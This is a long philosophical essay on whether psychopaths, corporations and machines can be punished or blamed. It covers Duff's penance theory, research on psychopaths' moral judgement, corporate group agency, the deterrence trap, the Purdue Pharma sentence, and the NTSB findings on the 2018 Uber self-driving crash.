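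Antony Duff sees punishment as a kind of secular penance and thinks a sentence should help the offender to feel guilty for the right reason. At trial, the court calls on him to answer a charge, and by convicting him it tells him that he did wrong. Conviction alone may not be enough, because people are good at putting uncomfortable thoughts aside. A sentence that takes up a vandal's evenings for six months makes it harder for him to forget the playground he wrecked. It also gives him a way to apologise, because repairing the swings takes more effort than saying sorry.

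Duff wants the offender to suffer the pain of repentance, not just any pain. If a pill made the vandal miserable for a week without making him think about the playground, it would achieve nothing Duff wants.

Duff does not think it is wrong to punish the many offenders who never repent. He sees punishment as an attempt to persuade, so it has to leave people free to remain unpersuaded. A defiant robber can understand the message and reject it, but it makes no sense to keep trying to persuade someone who could not possibly understand it. Ramplin and Ayob, in *Moral responsibility in psychopathy*, trace the claim that psychopaths are in this position to a 1977 article by Duff and to his *Psychopathy and answerability* (2010). On this view, psychopaths lack what they would need to take part in moral life, much as colour-blind people lack what they would need to join fully in talk about colours.

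If that is true of Carl, a court can no more call him to account than it could Donald Lang, although Carl understands every word of the charge. The state may still lock him up to protect pensioners, but it would be restraining him rather than punishing him in Duff's sense. In *The Responsibility of the Psychopathic Offender*, Christopher Ciocchetti reaches a similar conclusion about punishment meant to repair relationships. He argues that psychopaths have only diminished responsibility because they don't see their actions as part of a relationship.

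The philosopher Christopher Bennett asks less of the offender. In *The Apology Ritual* (2008), he argues that the state should make offenders do what a person who was truly sorry would feel bound to do, whether or not they are sorry. Carl could do this by working to repay the pensioner. In *Penal Coercion and the Apology Ritual*, Duff describes Bennett's theory as very like his own but wants to revise it. The difference matters most for someone like Carl. A court that makes the robber apologise at least gives him an opportunity to mean it, whereas Carl could only ever perform an apology, although the pensioner would presumably still want to be repaid.

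### Knowing the rules and being able to obey them

Duff's critics can also use the comparison with colour-blindness. A colour-blind driver knows that the top light means stop. If she drives through it because she is in a hurry, she deserves her fine, even though she has never seen red as other people do. Carl likewise knew that fraud was forbidden, and he could have left the pensioner alone.

Courts generally take this view. *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths* notes that in current legal practice a diagnosis of psychopathy does not remove criminal responsibility. The traditional insanity defence in England asks whether a disease of the mind prevented the defendant from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong, and Carl knew both. Hart thought the law could fairly punish people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. Carl had both, as well as the ordinary selfish reason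 to obey, which was to stay out of prison.

This is a good defence of punishing Carl, but it does not show that he deserves moral blame. Someone can know a rule without understanding why it matters, as a driver can know which light means stop without knowing why anyone should care about traffic. Matthew Talbert, who doubts that blame has to be a message to the wrongdoer, thinks Carl deserves blame anyway. Carl knows that the pensioner will be cold this winter, and he decides that this is no reason to leave her savings alone. Unlike a fox that raids her henhouse, he has made a judgement about her, and she can reasonably resent it even if nothing could ever have led him to a better one.

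Neil Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, replies that what Carl intends is not as bad as it looks. If Carl learned the rules without grasping what it is like to be hurt, he does not express the same contempt by breaking them as someone who does grasp it. Levy also argues that a person can fully intend to wrong someone *as a person* only if he understands what makes persons valuable. This seems to be a reason to blame Carl less than we would blame an ordinary swindler, but still to blame him. Baxter (2017) goes further, arguing that psychopaths at the extreme end of the scale, who cannot recognise other people as sources of value, are not morally responsible for ignoring those people's interests.

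Everyone in this dispute agrees that Carl knows the rules in some sense, but not on whether he understands them well enough to be blamed. Psychologists have tried to test what people diagnosed as psychopaths understand.

### Tests of moral knowledge

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other patients in English high-security hospitals. He used a task designed for children, who hear about acts such as hitting another child or talking in class and then say whether each would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Levy reports that children as young as three reliably distinguish the two kinds of rule, judging that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong.

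The psychopaths in Blair's study did not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They tended to insist that even talking in class would be wrong whatever the teacher said, whereas Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a mere breach of school rules. He suggested that they hoped for release and wanted to show that they had learned the rules. If so, their answers are better evidence of what they thought the hospital wanted to hear than of what they understood. But they also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients when explaining why something was wrong, which is harder to explain as an attempt to make a good impression.

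In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told participants how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs, so that condemning every act no longer gave them an advantage. Among 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, total psychopathy score did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. A sceptic could object that an offender might do well on this test just by knowing how other people would sort the list.

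In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men with no convictions. Some dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Others involved harm up close, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more readily, with no significant difference between the groups. They also gave similar answers when asked directly how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal.

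With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. On 4 of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to help others, the psychopaths approved of the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups did, but answers varied too much for this to count as a pattern. The researchers also asked "Would you" do it, which is not quite the same as asking whether it would be right. They did not test whether the men cared, but inferred that they didn't from their crimes, their checklist scores and a stress test in which the psychopaths' levels of the hormone cortisol did not rise.

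Other studies have found narrower differences. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders to judge stories about harm. The two groups mostly agreed, but the psychopaths were more forgiving of people who had hurt someone by accident, perhaps because they were less moved by the victim's suffering. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that, among people outside prison, those with more psychopathic traits judged physical harm much as others did but were more accepting of causing others fear. Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld pooled the research on psychopathy and moral judgement in 2018 and found only small differences overall.

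Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, accepts that psychopaths can state moral rules but denies that they appreciate them. Under many insanity laws, the test is whether the defendant could "appreciate" that his act was wrong, and Sinnott-Armstrong proposes to assess this by measuring automatic reactions. Most people who see a word like "murder" are readier to judge the next thing they see as bad. He and his collaborators found that this effect was weak or absent in prisoners who scored high on psychopathy, although other unpleasant words affected them normally. The reaction takes less than a second, so it would be hard to fake.

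He concludes that psychopaths are not accountable for core moral wrongs, and that courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them securely. A reaction of under a second is limited evidence for such a sweeping conclusion. A detective who has typed the word "murder" every day for thirty years might no longer react to it, even though she appreciates that murder is wrong. The experiment would be better evidence if the prisoners who lacked the reaction also differed in how they treated people.

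### Learning from a penalty

Cleckley thought that a psychopath's judgement was "not particularly modified by experience, however chastening his experiences may be" (quoted in The Conversation's *Why violent psychopaths don’t get punishment*). If he was right, even psychopaths who dislike prison would not change what they do because of it, so they lack more than an understanding of blame.

Gregory, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *Punishment and psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 50 men while they learned from small penalties. Twelve were violent offenders with both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, 20 were violent offenders with the disorder alone, and 18 had no criminal record. Each man saw two drawings, of animals or furniture, and chose one. The right choice usually won 100 points and the wrong one usually lost 100. After 20 or 25 rounds the researchers swapped the drawings'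 values without warning, so he had to learn from losing points to switch his choice.

The psychopathic offenders switched as well as the other two groups, with no significant difference in errors or speed. When they lost points after the swap, however, activity rose in their posterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps people adjust to unexpected results, whereas it fell in the other groups. Gregory and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that such men are simply insensitive to punishment.

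The Université de Montréal's headline for the study, *Psychopathic violent offenders’ brains can’t understand punishment*, is very hard to square with the fact that the men understood the penalties well enough to act on them. The paper is not entirely consistent either, since it says the results help explain a "severe impairment in learning from punishment" that did not appear in the experiment. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen an easy version of the task so that differences in performance would not distort the scans, and psychopaths have done worse than others on harder versions.

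That difficulty may not be specific to psychopathy. De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, compared 17 violent offenders who had antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy with 28 who had only the disorder and 21 men who had not offended. The two groups of offenders were about equally bad at learning from penalties and at changing their choices when the rewards changed, and both were worse than the non-offenders.

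A different weakness does seem to increase with psychopathy. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* reports an experiment with 15 violent offenders and 18 other men. People normally hesitate when they see a signal they have learned to associate with something unpleasant. The higher a man's psychopathy score, the less such a signal held him back. A man with a high score might work out the odds of prison correctly when he stops to think, yet not hesitate when he sees a police car.

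None of this shows that psychopaths cannot change their conduct because of a penalty. Losing points in a scanner is also a much milder penalty than five years in prison. The men lost points for mistakes such as picking the wrong drawing of a sofa, not for wrongdoing, so the experiments cannot show how they would respond to blame.

### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen argues that courts should stop using the diagnosis. He told The Marshall Project that more than a hundred brain-imaging studies had produced no consistent pattern, and that many had not properly allowed for drug use, head injuries or solitary confinement. He also denies that high scorers lack empathy, can't be helped by treatment, or are significantly more likely to offend again.

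The belief that treatment makes psychopaths worse owes a great deal to a 1992 study of patients at a Canadian institution, who went on to reoffend faster and more violently than a comparison group. Larsen says that the institution had been torturing them. The staff stripped patients naked, shut them in a closet for days and gave them hallucinogens. The study is therefore poor evidence about treatment. (It also hardly needs saying that the patients were wronged, whether or not any of them could feel guilt.)

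Larsen's most relevant evidence is a 2025 review he wrote with Sonya McLaren, Stephanie Griffiths and Jarkko Jalava. It covered 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklist. Green reports that 89% of the tests did not show that people with psychopathic traits had less empathy than others.

The review could have missed a small difference in empathy. If psychopaths were less empathetic by 0.3 standard deviations, and every study compared 20 of them with 20 other people, about 85% of the tests would miss the difference. But if psychopaths had almost no empathy, the difference would be far larger, and even small studies would nearly always detect it. So the review is strong evidence against the popular image of psychopaths, provided that the tests measured empathy.

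Green doubts that they did. Many of them asked people to recognise emotions in photographs or to describe themselves in questionnaires, and a man can recognise fear in a face without being troubled by it. She suggests that a psychopath may have some basic empathy but be able to switch it off when it gets in his way. An experiment by Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) supports something like this. When 18 psychopathic offenders watched videos of hands hurting or caressing each other, their brains responded less than those of 26 other men. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, most of the difference disappeared.

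Green's suggestion may keep the diagnosis defensible, but it makes the diagnosis a weaker excuse. We might hesitate to blame a man who couldn't care about his victim, but we ordinarily blame people who could have cared and didn't bother.

Critics also defend the checklist as a way of predicting crime. Green cites recent evidence that it helps to identify people who will reoffend or break prison rules. The forensic psychologist Henry Richards told The Marshall Project that Larsen offers no convincing alternative explanation of why a small number of people commit so many crimes. But a test can predict crime without measuring conscience. In 2010 Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid pooled the research on predicting violence and found that, for men, the items about personality and emotion predicted it no better than chance. The predictions came from the items about impulsive and antisocial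 behaviour, as one would expect, since men who have often broken the law tend to break it again.

Richards also complains that Larsen attacks views many researchers have already given up, such as the belief that psychopathy is untreatable. The complaint may be fair to those researchers, but it supports Larsen's case against philosophers who still rely on those views.

### If no real offender is like Carl

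Philosophers who disagree about whether responsibility requires a capacity for guilt have used psychopaths as examples on both sides. Some think psychopaths are obviously not fully responsible and infer that it does, while others think they obviously are responsible and infer that it does not. Both inferences assume that psychopaths cannot feel guilt. If many people with the diagnosis can, these judgments about psychopaths don't show whether responsibility requires that capacity.

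Individual cases have the same problem. Ted Bundy, who murdered many young women in the 1970s, smiled in court and showed no remorse, and most people are quite sure that he deserved blame. But his behavior at trial doesn't establish that he felt no remorse, or that he was unable to feel it. The twelve men in Gregory's psychopathic group also varied a good deal, scoring between 6 and 13 on the items about personality and emotion, well short of the maximum. We can therefore infer little about any one man's conscience from even a firm diagnosis. To find out whether an offender can understand blame, a court will have to assess him individually rather than rely on his total score.

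Duff's argument does not depend on the diagnosis. He can say that if anyone is wholly unable to see why wronging people matters, calling that person to repentance is pointless. Carl then becomes a thought experiment, like Aquinas's demons but easier to believe in, since most of us know somebody who feels less guilt than he should.

It also matters whether Carl lost his capacity for guilt or never had one. Suppose an honest woman took a pill like the burglar's, but it removed her guilt instead of her dread of prison, and she stole from a friend that night. She would still know why her friend's savings mattered, because she had cared about such things all her life, and most people would probably blame her at least a little. Carl, as Duff would describe him, has never had that knowledge. Guilt may help people learn why such things matter but not be necessary once they know, just as language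 seems to help people understand other minds but may not be necessary once they do. To test this, psychologists would need to study people who had never felt guilt, and they can't identify those people by a high score on Hare's checklist.

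## Corporations: punishment with no body to hurt

Lord Thurlow, Lord Chancellor of England in the late eighteenth century, reputedly asked why anyone would look for a conscience in a corporation, which has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, repeats a story that Thurlow added in a stage whisper that it ought to have both, but thinks the story is probably apocryphal. Church courts had faced the problem about souls much earlier. They used to excommunicate corporations, until Pope Innocent IV forbade it in the thirteenth century because a corporation had no soul to lose. (Later church courts were less careful about insects.)

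Courts now convict corporations of crimes as serious as manslaughter. This doesn't show that corporations are moral agents, because the law can treat almost anything as a person when that is convenient. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) mentions a river in New Zealand that is a legal person, and nobody thinks the river is a moral agent.

A corporation can act only through people's bodies. In *The Body Corporate*, Diamantis observes that legal scholars have largely neglected the question of which parts of a company count as the body that breaks the law. Someone who thinks that a moral agent needs a living body could say that a corporation has thousands of them, because its employees are alive, although the company is not ill when one of them catches flu.

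A company does have to keep itself going. It must earn enough to pay its bills or it may cease to exist, and it replaces its staff over the years much as organisms, in Jonas's account, replace their matter. But few people would conclude from this that a company minds going bankrupt, or that a tulip minds wilting.

### A decision that every director opposes

The American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations are moral persons. He pointed out that every company has a structure for making decisions, which includes a chart of who answers to whom and rules for telling which decisions are the company's own. If an airline's directors follow those rules when they vote to buy new planes, the airline has bought the planes intentionally, even if some directors had personal reasons for voting yes, such as pleasing the chairman.

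Perhaps "the airline decided" is just a short way of saying what the directors decided. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue against this in *Group Agency* (2011), using a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company's policy is to sell a heater if both its valve and its casing are safe, and not otherwise. Three directors consider the evidence:

| | Is the valve safe? | Is the casing safe? | Should the company sell the heater? |
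|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. Two of the three directors think the valve is safe and two think the casing is safe, yet two oppose selling the heater. The company cannot act on all three majority answers, so it needs a rule for choosing between them. If the directors vote only on the parts and let the policy determine whether to sell, the company will sell the heater even though two of them think it shouldn't.

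Suppose the wiring must also be safe. Ana thinks only the wiring is dangerous, Ben only the casing, and Clara only the valve. Each part passes by two votes to one, so the company sells a heater that all three directors consider unsafe. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. On linked questions like these, no rule that gives members equal weight and treats every question alike can guarantee complete and consistent answers.

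This mismatch does not by itself make a group an agent. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight may be a number that nobody guessed, but the crowd is not an agent. The company is a better candidate because it acts on its conclusions and has to take them into account later. If a customer complains about the valve next year, the staff will start from the official finding that the valve is safe, and may have to revise it.

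CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) quotes the legal scholar Albert Alschuler, who thinks blaming a corporation makes no more sense than blaming "a dagger, a fountain pen, a Chevrolet". The comparison seems unfair because a corporation, unlike a pen, can change its policy after a complaint. But it is a useful reminder that people write a company's rules and can usually override them. The three directors could have stopped the heater from going on sale if they had compared notes beforehand, and they are to blame if they knew the result and did nothing.

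The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces disagreements about blaming groups to a deeper dispute over whether facts about individuals can, in principle, explain everything that groups do. The heater example doesn't settle that dispute, because the votes and the rule together fully explain the sale.

The case for blaming the company is stronger if the directors voted by post and never learned the result. Suppose the heater then burns a child. Each director gave an honest opinion and expected the company not to sell a dangerous heater. Pettit has argued that if we don't hold groups responsible in such cases, there may be nobody who can fully answer for the harm. This is a good practical reason to make the company pay for the child's treatment. But wanting someone to blame doesn't show that anyone is to blame, and it is still an open question whether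 a company can understand that it has done wrong.

### Guilt without anyone feeling guilty

If Macnamara is right that a responsible agent must be capable of guilt, a company doesn't seem to qualify, because only the people in it feel anything. Björnsson and Hess (2017) reply in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* that guilt matters because of what it does. A guilty person believes she is to blame, keeps her attention on what she did, accepts other people's anger, makes amends and tries to change. She does these things because she did wrong, not merely to improve her reputation. They argue that a company could have a state that does all this, whether or not we call it guilt.

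Björnsson and Hess imagine a chemical manufacturer called Acme. A competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river, and there is a public outcry. Acme investigates, finds that the accusation may be true, and its board votes unanimously that the company is responsible. It then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins an expensive cleanup. Over time its employees become more careful with chemicals. Björnsson and Hess point out that all this could happen even if every employee privately thought Acme had done nothing wrong, since people at work often carry out policies they disagree with.

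One worry is that Acme is just like Carl, the swindler who could only perform an apology. Björnsson and Hess answer that a company may have adopted a policy of apologising to protect its image, but now apologise simply because it has done harm. Human remorse may likewise have evolved because it was useful, and we don't call it insincere for that reason. This reply is fair, but Acme illustrates it poorly because Acme acts only after the outcry, when any well-advised company would do the same. The example would be more convincing if Acme had discovered the pollution first and reported itself.

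LeBar (2019) stresses that Björnsson and Hess must show that the company itself, and not just its members, has the abilities of a moral agent. This is difficult because Acme's conscience seems to come from its employees. Björnsson and Hess suggest that a company could hire people who understand guilt especially well and give them authority. If everybody at Acme were like Carl, the company could still follow its written policy on pollution, but it would probably miss any wrong that the policy did not mention. Björnsson and Hess would reply that a human being's conscience also depends on processes in her brain. But Acme's employees, unlike the parts of her brain, are moral agents who could refuse to cooperate and resign.

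Björnsson and Hess also consider the objection that guilt has to hurt, because people who are angry with a wrongdoer want it to feel pain over what it did. They answer that a company that recognises its fault will be in conflict with its own habits and earlier commitments, and that this conflict is disruptive and unwelcome, as pain is. A failed change of payroll software is also disruptive and unwelcome, but it doesn't come from recognising a fault. The conflict they describe might satisfy someone who wants Acme to take the river seriously, but probably not someone who wants it to suffer.

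The legal scholar Joel Bakan argued in 2004 that many existing corporations fit the profile of a psychopath. The comparison may be unfair to both psychopaths and corporations, given the doubts about that diagnosis. But even if it is accurate, a company with no conscience, unlike Carl, can remedy that by setting up an ethics office, changing whom it promotes and rewriting its policies. Björnsson and Hess think that public anger may therefore be worthwhile even when a company cannot yet respond to it properly, because the pressure might lead it to develop that ability. Chappell said something similar about parents who treat a toddler as kind before he is.

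If Acme is a moral agent, it can do wrong but has no moral status, the reverse of an infant. Hardly anyone thinks we owe a company concern for its own sake, or that closing one down is like killing someone. Björnsson and Hess deny that their argument commits them to giving corporations moral status. Anyone who thinks every moral agent is owed respect in its own right must either accept that Acme is owed it or find a reason to deny that Acme is a moral agent.

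### Why a large enough fine may be impossible

A court cannot imprison a company, so it usually imposes a fine. Coffee, an American law professor, identified a limit on what fines can do, which he called the "deterrence trap". Suppose a company can gain an amount *G* from a crime, its chance of being caught and convicted is *p*, and the fine is *F*. If the company cares only about money, the fine will deter it only if the expected cost of the crime is greater than the gain:

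*p* × *F* > *G*, or equivalently *F* > *G* / *p*

But the company cannot pay a fine *F* greater than its total wealth *W*, so no fine can deter the crime unless *p* × *W* is greater than *G*.

Suppose a company worth $100 million can gain $10 million by breaking the law, with a 5% chance of being caught. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $10 million divided by 0.05, or $200 million, which the company cannot pay. Even if the court took everything, the expected cost would be 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, which is half the gain. If the company still had the $10 million when it was caught, the court could take that too, but the expected cost would rise only to $5.5 million. Threatening a billion-dollar fine would make no difference, because the company would be ruined either way.

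A company worth a billion dollars could pay a fine of more than $200 million, so the trap mainly affects companies that are small compared with what they can gain. The threat of losing everything would be enough to deter the smaller company if its chance of being caught rose from 5% to just over 10%. Human offenders have limited wealth too, but a court can threaten them with prison.

*Branding Corporate Criminals* (Thomas and Diamantis, 2024) reports that, on the best available estimates, only about 5% of corporate crimes are discovered. Any estimate of undiscovered crimes must be rough, but this one suggests that the numbers in the example are plausible. The paper also cites a US Sentencing Commission review, which found that nearly a third of the organisations sentenced since 1992 could not pay some or all of their fines.

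Even a fine that the company could afford might not deter the people who make its decisions. Coffee imagines a middle manager who can meet a profit target only by breaking the law. The authorities have a 40% chance of catching the company if he breaks the law, but he has a 50% chance of losing his job if he doesn't. The crime may be a terrible bet for the company and still attract him, because the company would pay most of the fine, while he is the one who could be fired for missing the target.

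The cost of a fine also spreads to people who had nothing to do with the crime. "When the corporation catches a cold, someone else sneezes," Coffee writes. Shareholders lose first, because their shares are worth less, and then creditors, whose loans become riskier. If the fine is severe, the company may lay off workers. If it has little competition, it may raise its prices, so a company punished for overcharging its customers could make them pay the fine. Coffee thinks this helps explain why judges have been reluctant to impose large fines on corporations.

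He proposed instead that a convicted company should issue new shares and give them to a fund for victims of crime. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, but it would lose no cash, so it would have less reason to dismiss workers or raise prices. Shareholders who knew nothing about the crime would still lose, though some of them may have profited from it.

More than forty years later, Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, still thought that corporate criminal liability could play a critical part in deterring misconduct but largely fails to do so at present. Admati, Pfleiderer and Atkinson (2026), in *Profitable Misconduct*, cite abundant evidence that law enforcement often fails to deter corporations. The deterrence trap cannot fully explain this failure, since prosecutors also settle many cases on generous terms.

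### Court-ordered bad publicity

Peter French proposed shaming the company instead. In a 1985 article he called this the "Hester Prynne Sanction", after the heroine of Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter*, whose neighbours make her wear a red A for adultery. A court would order the company to pay for publicity about its own crime. French thought that a fine lets a company treat its crime as a debt to pay off, whereas shame damages its self-image, which it can repair only by becoming a different sort of company. The proposal addresses a problem also seen at the Haifa day-care centres, where parents treated a fine as a price.

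Fisse had already argued in 1971, in *The Use of Publicity as a Criminal Sanction Against Business Corporations*, that such publicity should aim to lower a company's prestige rather than cost it money. American courts have occasionally tried the idea. The ABA Journal's *Is 'Scarlet Letter Sentencing' Experiencing an Upswing?* describes a court-ordered advertisement in the *Boston Herald* in which the Rockmore Co. admitted and apologised for discharging human waste into the sea off Massachusetts. A former prosecutor who supported such sentences said they also satisfy the public, who may feel that a company has got off lightly if it only has to pay money.

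Thomas and Diamantis note that federal sentencing guidelines have allowed judges to order bad publicity since 1992, but judges have done so barely a handful of times. They suggest making a convicted company display the letter F, for "felon", in a circle after its name on its products and communications, which would be harder to overlook. They would never brand a human being, but they think a company has no dignity to injure and feels no pain. It does have a reputation, and by one estimate brands account for more than 30% of the market value of public companies.

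The effect would depend on whether customers could go elsewhere. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to manslaughter over 84 deaths in a wildfire, and a court fined it about $3.5 million. A household disgusted by this could hardly stop using electricity. An F on its labels could do more harm to a clothing company, but its shop assistants might lose their jobs if customers stayed away.

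Publicity may also face the deterrence trap. If a company cares about its reputation only because it brings in sales, losing it cannot cost more than the company is worth. Publicity can deter better than a fine only if it affects someone who cares about the company's good name for its own sake. French thought the company itself could care in this way. Even if he was wrong, its managers certainly can, and a manager may be ashamed to tell her children where she works even after the company's profits recover.

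### The sentence of Purdue Pharma

On 28 April 2026, a federal judge in New Jersey sentenced Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The company had pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiring to defraud the United States and to pay illegal kickbacks. According to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, Purdue marketed its drugs from 2007 to 2017 to hundreds of prescribers it had good reason to suspect of prescribing them without a legitimate medical purpose. It also misled the government about its efforts to keep the drugs off the black market and paid doctors to prescribe more of them.

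Purdue's sentence was a $3.544 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture, totaling $5.544 billion. But Purdue was bankrupt, and the government had agreed to credit up to $1.775 billion against the forfeiture for money that went to state, local and tribal governments. AP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) reports that the federal government agreed to collect only the remaining $225 million, about 4% of the total.

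The federal government had a good reason not to collect more, because it was competing with the people Purdue had harmed for a bankrupt company's limited money. The lawsuits that specified a sum claimed more than $40 trillion in total, which no company could have paid. If the government had insisted on the whole fine, less would have been left for addiction treatment and bereaved families. Coffee's list of the people who bear a company's fine could therefore include the company's own victims.

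Most of the money comes from the Sackler family, who owned Purdue and are to contribute up to $7 billion over fifteen years to a wider settlement. Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026) puts that settlement at $7.4 billion. The family received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018, though they said nearly half went on taxes for the business. By their account, they kept somewhat more than $5 billion from those years, so they may have to pay back more than that. But they have had time to invest the money, and paying $7 billion over fifteen years costs less than paying it all today.

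The Sacklers' loss is real, but it is not punishment in the strict sense, because they are settling lawsuits and no criminal court has convicted them. Prosecutors charged only the company. The judge, Madeline Cox Arleo, said she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, while those who started the epidemic would serve no sentence. Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge* (2026) reports that she apologised to the victims as she accepted the deal, which she called "the best choice that I have".

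The victims receive the least in proportion to what they lost. *Purdue Pharma to Be Sentenced, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (Knauth, 2026) puts the fund for individuals at $865 million. AP expected each successful claimant to get about $8,000 to $16,000, while lawyers and other professionals had already cost the parties $1 billion. Alexis Pluis, whose son died in 2014, told the court she expected nothing because she could not find medical records from 23 years earlier to prove that a doctor had prescribed him OxyContin.

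Purdue's chairman, Steve Miller, also spoke, saying, "I deeply apologize on behalf of the company for everything they did." His "they" is understandable, because he had become chairman to guide Purdue through its bankruptcy and had not run it during its crimes, but the word is odd in a company's own apology. In Björnsson and Hess's terms, Purdue had accepted that it was to blame and was making amends, but the people who had run it during its crimes did not have to apologise.

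### Whether anything happened to Purdue

Under the settlement, Purdue ceases to exist and a new company, Knoa Pharma, replaces it. The states appoint its board, and its aim is to combat the opioid crisis. Dissolving a company is more like hanging the sow of Falaise than executing a person, to which it is often compared, because neither the company nor the sow could be expected to learn from the punishment. But the hanging removed the animal that had killed the baby, whereas dissolving a company leaves the people who made its decisions free to work elsewhere.

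Purdue's punishment also included publicity. The court required it to make documents about its crimes public, and the settlement requires the release of millions of its internal papers. French would presumably approve, but Purdue no longer exists, so it has no reputation to lose. Any shame will fall on people, including the Sacklers, who have agreed not to object if museums remove their name.

Bryson and her co-authors think that penalties against corporations work only through the people in them, and Chesterman says that the threat of a fine is really aimed at human managers. To test whether a fine can also harm the company itself, suppose that a $50 million fine prevents a company from building a factory it has planned for years. A billionaire then compensates every shareholder, creditor, worker and customer for their losses from the fine, but gives the company nothing. No person is worse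 off, but the company still cannot build its factory.

On Hart's definition, the company has been punished, because losing $50 million is normally unwelcome. If French, List and Pettit are right that a company can have aims of its own, the fine has also frustrated those aims, much as Aquinas's fire frustrates a demon by confining it. But the demon is tormented by knowing that it is confined, and nothing in this story is tormented. Anyone who thinks wrongdoers should suffer would say the billionaire had cancelled the punishment.

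He would also have cancelled most of the fine's power to deter. If managers knew in advance that he would compensate everybody, the fine would discourage only those who cared about the factory for its own sake. So Bryson and her co-authors seem to be right about what makes corporate penalties effective, at least while human beings run the companies. But a penalty might still change the company itself. A court could order the company to change how it pays its managers, so that none of them has to choose between breaking the law and losing his job. The company might then behave better for decades, under managers who had never heard of the original crime and had never been punished for it.

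## Machines that kill: whether what cannot suffer can be punished

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person to die in a collision with such a car. It belonged to Uber, the ride-hailing company, and an employee named Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if anything went wrong. Nobody tried to punish the car. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and a judge later put Vasquez on probation.

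Penalties on a company work mainly through its managers and owners, but a car has no members who could mind if it were penalized. Some philosophers think this is a reason to keep more capable machines out of war, because such machines could commit atrocities for which nobody would deserve punishment. Others reply that a machine might deserve blame even if it felt nothing.

### What the Uber car detected

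The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its sensors first detected Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
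| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Staying still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

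Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman walking across the road, it ignored where she had been before, so it kept treating her as an object that had just appeared. The car was about 50 metres away when it first classified her as a bicycle, and it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set on its braking. If it had begun to brake then, it could probably have stopped in time.

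The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and they had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Vasquez, the driver, had been looking down and took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

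The authorities said Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on another phone, and that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case against Uber, had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

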